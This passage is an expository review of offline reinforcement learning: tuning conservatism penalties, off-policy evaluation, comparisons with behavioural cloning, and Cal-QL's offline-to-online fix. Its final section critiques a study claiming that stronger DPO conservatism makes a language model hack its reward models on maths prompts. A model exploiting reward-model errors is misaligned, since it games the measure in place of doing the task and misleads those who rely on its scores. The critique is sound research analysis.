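Every conservative method has at least one setting that controls how closely the policy keeps to the data, such as β in the KL penalty or α in conservative Q-learning (CQL). A user with only a fixed dataset has to choose that setting without seeing how the resulting policy performs. With an optimised language model, a user can quickly find out that the KL penalty is too weak by reading a few responses, but the same check on an insulin policy would mean treating patients with it.

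### Too weak or too strong

Suppose an ensemble estimates the values of three insulin doses, and the algorithm subtracts k times the ensemble's standard deviation from each estimate.

| Dose | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 60 | 2 | 60 |
| Higher dose, less common in the records | 68 | 6 | 68 |
| 60 units, never recorded | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The algorithm finds the best dose only if k is between about 0.86 and 2. With a smaller k it picks 60 units, and with a larger k it picks the standard dose, as imitation would. The user can't work out this range, because it depends on the last column of the table. If 60 units were truly worth 80, a k below 0.86 would be the right choice, and the records would look the same.

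The best strength also differs between tasks, as it did when researchers added penalties to NEUBAY, the method that averages over plausible models. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that learns from the records of 30 related tasks and must then adapt to new ones. The method trains partly on simulated steps and lowers their estimated values, much as COMBO does. On two tasks where a robot must run at a target speed, performance was clearly worse with a penalty weight of 5 than with 0.5 or 1. On a third task, steering a point to a goal, the weight made little difference. Removing the penalty hurt performance in many of the eight environments but slightly improved it for a hopping robot. The results average only three seeds, but they don't point to one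 weight that would suit every task.

### Estimating a policy's value from the records

One way to choose the strength is to train policies with several settings and estimate the value of each from the records, an approach called off-policy evaluation. The most direct method, importance sampling, averages the returns of recorded episodes, giving more weight to those the new policy would be more likely to produce. In the earlier example with two actions and 20 steps, only about one episode in a million would get any weight. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the length of the task.

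Fitted Q evaluation avoids these weights. It trains a Q-function with the Bellman update, using the action that the candidate policy would choose in each next state, and then averages the values at the starting states. Because the update does not maximize over actions, it lacks the upward bias of Q-learning. But if the candidate policy gives 60 units, the target relies on an estimate for that dose, so the evaluation has the same extrapolation error as training.

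The optimiser's curse returns when the user picks the candidate with the highest estimate. Among 30 equally good candidates with independent normal errors, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high on average. The errors are probably largest for policies trained with the weakest penalties, because those policies depart furthest from the data. As a result, the user may choose a penalty that is too weak.

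Fitted Q evaluation also has its own settings, such as the network design. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) points out that there is no apparent reason why choosing these should be easier than the original problem. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) finds that the method's estimates correlate poorly with true performance.

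*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier and larger study, reports more encouraging results. It confirms that offline algorithms are sensitive to their settings, but also finds that, with a careful choice of learning algorithm and value-estimation method, users can rank policies from logged data reliably enough to find one close to the best in the set. A user with a new kind of dataset would have to assume that the same choices work there.

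### Rankings depend on the number of trials

Most papers avoid the problem by testing many settings in the environment and reporting the best result. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, examined how much this affects the conclusions. They took another group's published results for every setting it had tried and calculated the best score a user could expect from testing only a few randomly chosen policies. The table gives returns for the hopping robot.

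| Method | 1 policy tested | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 (3 settings) |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 (30 settings) |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 1,826 | 1,986 | 2,062 (12 settings) |
| MOPO | 11 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 46 | 78 (30 settings) |

A user who could test no more than four policies would do better with behavioural cloning than with CQL. A paper would normally report only the last column, where CQL is far ahead, but that column compares the best of 30 attempts with the best of 3. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave every method the same number of settings in their own experiments on energy management, finance and industrial control, and cloning was still competitive with CQL and TD3+BC when few trials were available.

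They also compared rules for deciding which policies to test. With a small budget, choosing at random could compete with the offline selection rules. The action difference rule, which compares a policy's actions with the recorded ones, did reasonably well across a range of tasks. But if such a rule favours small differences, relying on it alone would tend to select the most conservative policy available.

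Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most earlier work was not strictly offline, because it used trials in the environment to choose settings before reporting a result. They also object to papers that specify different settings for each task, since this amounts to proposing a different method each time. In their protocol, a method consists of an algorithm and one fixed range for each setting. The evaluation then has four steps:

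1. Draw settings at random from the fixed ranges, train 20 policies, and record each policy's scores over many episodes.
2. Select 8 of the 20 policies. A bandit algorithm, which balances trying uncertain options against repeating good ones, decides which to test next, and each test reveals the score of one episode.
3. After each test, note the true average score of the policy that currently looks best.
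4. Repeat the second and third steps 500 times and average the results.

Jackson and colleagues applied the protocol to ten algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of trials on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. On the datasets that did not involve locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth and did not beat behavioural cloning at any number of trials. Their inventors originally tested them only on locomotion. The locomotion averages for model-based methods are therefore a poor guide to other tasks.

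More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. Some ReBRAC policies for the hopping robot had a lower average score than others but a higher best score, and Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. Suppose a steady policy always scores 80, while an erratic one scores 100 in 40% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 64. If the user tests each policy once, the erratic one scores higher 40% of the time. With seven such erratic policies instead of one, an erratic policy scores highest 97% of the time. Testing each policy repeatedly would solve this, but a user with a small budget may not be able to.

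The protocol also gives a fairer way to develop methods. When Jackson and colleagues replaced ReBRAC's imitation term with weighted imitation like IQL's, the new method outperformed ReBRAC at every number of trials on six of the nine datasets. But they chose the idea after seeing which two methods did best on the same datasets, so it still needs testing on new ones.

### When offline learning should beat imitation

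Behavioural cloning has no penalty to tune, and it ignores the rewards. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, derive bounds on how far each approach falls short of the best policy. They assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

- imitation: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N
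- conservative reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

where S is the number of states, N the number of records, H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of the task, and C the coverage coefficient of the best policy, which is 1 if an expert collected the data.

With 100 states, a discount of 0.99 and a million records of perfect expert data, the upper bound on the loss is 0.01 for imitation and 0.11 for reinforcement learning. If C rises to 1.01, the bound for imitation rises to 0.51, while the bound for reinforcement learning stays at about 0.11. More data would not reduce the extra 0.50, because a cloned policy copies the flaws in the data however many records it has. These bounds describe how the loss can grow, but they do not predict which method will perform better on a particular task.

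For perfect expert data, Kumar and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on imitation by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. Reinforcement learning should have an advantage if the starting states change at deployment, because C then exceeds 1 even if the expert made no mistakes. It should also help if only a few states are critical, meaning that most actions there are bad. For example, a robot can cross a wide room by many routes but needs a precise action at a narrow doorway. Reinforcement learning can use the rewards to learn that all the routes are good enough, whereas imitation has to learn the expert's choices everywhere.

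Conservative learning should have the greatest advantage over imitation on long tasks with imperfect data. If the records cover the states that matter, its bound can grow with √H, while the bound for imitating an equal amount of expert data grows with H. Reinforcement learning can also combine useful parts of different episodes, as in the maze tasks.

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions with CQL. The table shows success rates in percent for several tasks with expert data, averaged over three seeds.

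| Task | Behavioural cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| Medium maze, varied starting points | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| Robot arm, open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Robot arm, close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Robot hand, door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |

On the 11 tasks with expert data, untuned CQL scored higher than cloning on one and lower on nine, and both scored zero on the other. After tuning, CQL scored higher on eight and lower on two, though some of the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds.

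Kumar and colleagues did the tuning without running trials in the environment. When the Q-values became extremely negative, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. When the values were fairly stable, they used a regulariser that lets the network fit more detail. They acknowledge that this procedure does not solve every tuning problem. The comparison otherwise favours cloning, because they scored it at its best point during training.

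Imperfect data helped far more than tuning. On the three robot-arm tasks, CQL trained on a noisy expert's records succeeded 86%, 90% and 92% of the time, while cloning an equal amount of clean expert data succeeded only 15%, 17% and 33%. Someone who can collect failed attempts safely may therefore gain more from doing so than from adjusting the penalty, but a hospital cannot deliberately give patients bad doses to collect such data.

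### Why online training can begin with a decline

Many users can eventually train the policy further on new experience. This should correct the remaining errors, but with CQL it often makes the policy worse at first. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) attributes this drop to value estimates that are too low.

Low estimates do no harm offline if they leave the ranking of actions unchanged. New experience can disturb that ranking by correcting some estimates before others. Suppose the policy's usual dose is truly worth 80 but CQL estimates it at 20, while a worse dose is truly worth 40 but estimated at 10. The policy tries the worse dose while exploring, and training raises its estimate towards 40. Once that estimate passes 20, the policy switches to the worse dose, and it recovers only when the usual dose's estimate also rises. Nakamoto and colleagues call this unlearning. When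 they trained a robot arm to pick up objects using camera images, CQL's success rate fell at the start of online training and recovered while its Q-values rose to their true scale.

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) changes one line of CQL's loss. Where CQL's penalty averages Q(s, a) over the policy's actions, Cal-QL averages

max(Q(s, a), V(s)),

where V(s) is the value of the behaviour policy. Once an estimate is below V(s), lowering it further does not reduce the loss, so the penalty stops pushing it down. The algorithm can calculate V(s) without bootstrapping, by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each state in the recorded episodes.

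Suppose that, in the example, the clinicians' behaviour is worth 60 and the usual dose is worth 80. Calibration should keep the estimate for the usual dose near 60 or above, so a dose worth 40 can't displace it, but a dose worth 70 still could. Calibration therefore guards against falling below the clinicians' level but doesn't prevent every decline. With neural networks, Cal-QL can't guarantee that every estimate stays at or above that level.

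Nakamoto and colleagues explain the trade-off by splitting the policy's shortfall into two parts:

(best possible value − estimated value) + (estimated value − policy's true value).

Pessimism keeps the second part small but enlarges the first. The floor at V(s) limits the first part, most effectively if the behaviour policy is already good.

The method was tested on 11 tasks involving mazes, a kitchen, a robot hand and a robot arm. In the table, regret is the average shortfall during online training, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

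| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL offline, then no penalty online | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

On the task of turning a pen in a robot hand, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Dropping the penalty when online training began was worse on average than keeping it, and ended with a score of zero on four tasks.

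Cal-QL's floor on values matters most when the data is narrow. Nakamoto and colleagues built a maze dataset in which a scripted controller always went from the same start to the same goal. CQL's values were far too low, and its performance fell when online training began and did not recover. Cal-QL's performance did not fall. On a maze dataset with broad coverage, the floor was almost never needed and the two methods performed similarly.

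*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that Cal-QL, despite its calibration, can still lose some of what it learned offline. It describes an alternative, warm-start reinforcement learning, which first runs the offline policy for a while to fill a new replay buffer. This approach depends on the quality of the offline data.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), online training with IQL lowered the policy's average value in almost all cases, while Cal-QL improved it more often. On the hopping robot, IQL's performance dropped sharply, then recovered and ended above its starting level after a million steps. IQL is not designed to push values down, so overly low estimates are unlikely to be the only cause of such declines. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures to rapidly growing errors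 on the offline data and diverging Q-values. It classifies cases by how well the offline policy performs compared with the dataset.

The Cal-QL paper did not consider online tasks that differ from the offline one. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such a change on a running robot with random data. Cal-QL's relative drop in performance was about eight times as large on new tasks as on the original one (17.2 against 2.1). Across 24 runs in the same paper, the median recovery time was 12,000 steps, and all runs recovered within 38,000. That is a short delay in a simulator, but a real robot could do damage in that time. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

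### Does offline conservatism increase reward hacking?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a related problem affects language models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on human preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using three values of β. A larger β keeps the model closer to its reference policy. They then gave each version school mathematics problems as prompts and trained it online to maximise the average score from three smaller reward models. They measured the true reward as the share of correct answers.

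Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by the gap between the reward models' score and the true reward, each divided by its starting level. They sum this gap over the online run, counting negative gaps as zero. The damage was 31.1 at β = 0.310, 43.0 at β = 1.000 and 145.8 at β = 2.379. They conclude that stronger offline conservatism leads to more reward hacking.

If β had no effect, three results would still fall in this order one time in six. Three points are therefore too few to produce the p-value below 0.05 that the paper reports for the ordering. The paper also includes no error bars or repeated runs to show how much the damage varies at a single β.

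The experiment also does not isolate the effect of offline conservatism, because the online stage had its own penalty for departing from the starting checkpoint, with a weight proportional to β. For the same departure, the most conservative version's online penalty was therefore about 7.7 times as large as the least conservative version's, so either stage could have caused the difference.

The damage measure may also be distorted. In the run with the smallest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million, which could result from dividing by a starting level close to zero. For example, if the first accuracy measurement was zero, the tiny constant that prevents division by zero would turn a later accuracy of 36% into a gap of about −3 million. Because the measure ignores negative gaps, this would also make that run look less damaged than the others. The gap was negative for most of the training in all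 three runs, so its positive part is a doubtful summary of what happened.

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a large β makes the model's responses less varied, so that they fall outside the reward models' training data and exploit errors there. Their measurements offer little support for this. Entropy, a measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions before online training, and the most conservative version became slightly more varied during it. Its responses were also the closest to the reward models' training data, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but that does not explain why.

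The theory has a similar problem. The paper's proposition states that entropy never rises as β grows, but the proof concludes that entropy never falls. The proof also omits a term for the reference policy, and when that term is included, entropy can move in either direction. In the earlier example, where the reference policy gives a detailed answer 10% of the time and training favours that answer, entropy is 0.22 nats at β = 0.2, 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.33 when β is very large.

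The claim is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Cal-QL's results make it plausible that too much offline conservatism can harm later learning, but those results concern badly scaled Q-values, and DPO does not train a Q-function. A fairer test would hold the online penalty fixed, vary only the offline β over several seeds, and report both the raw accuracies and the reward models' scores.
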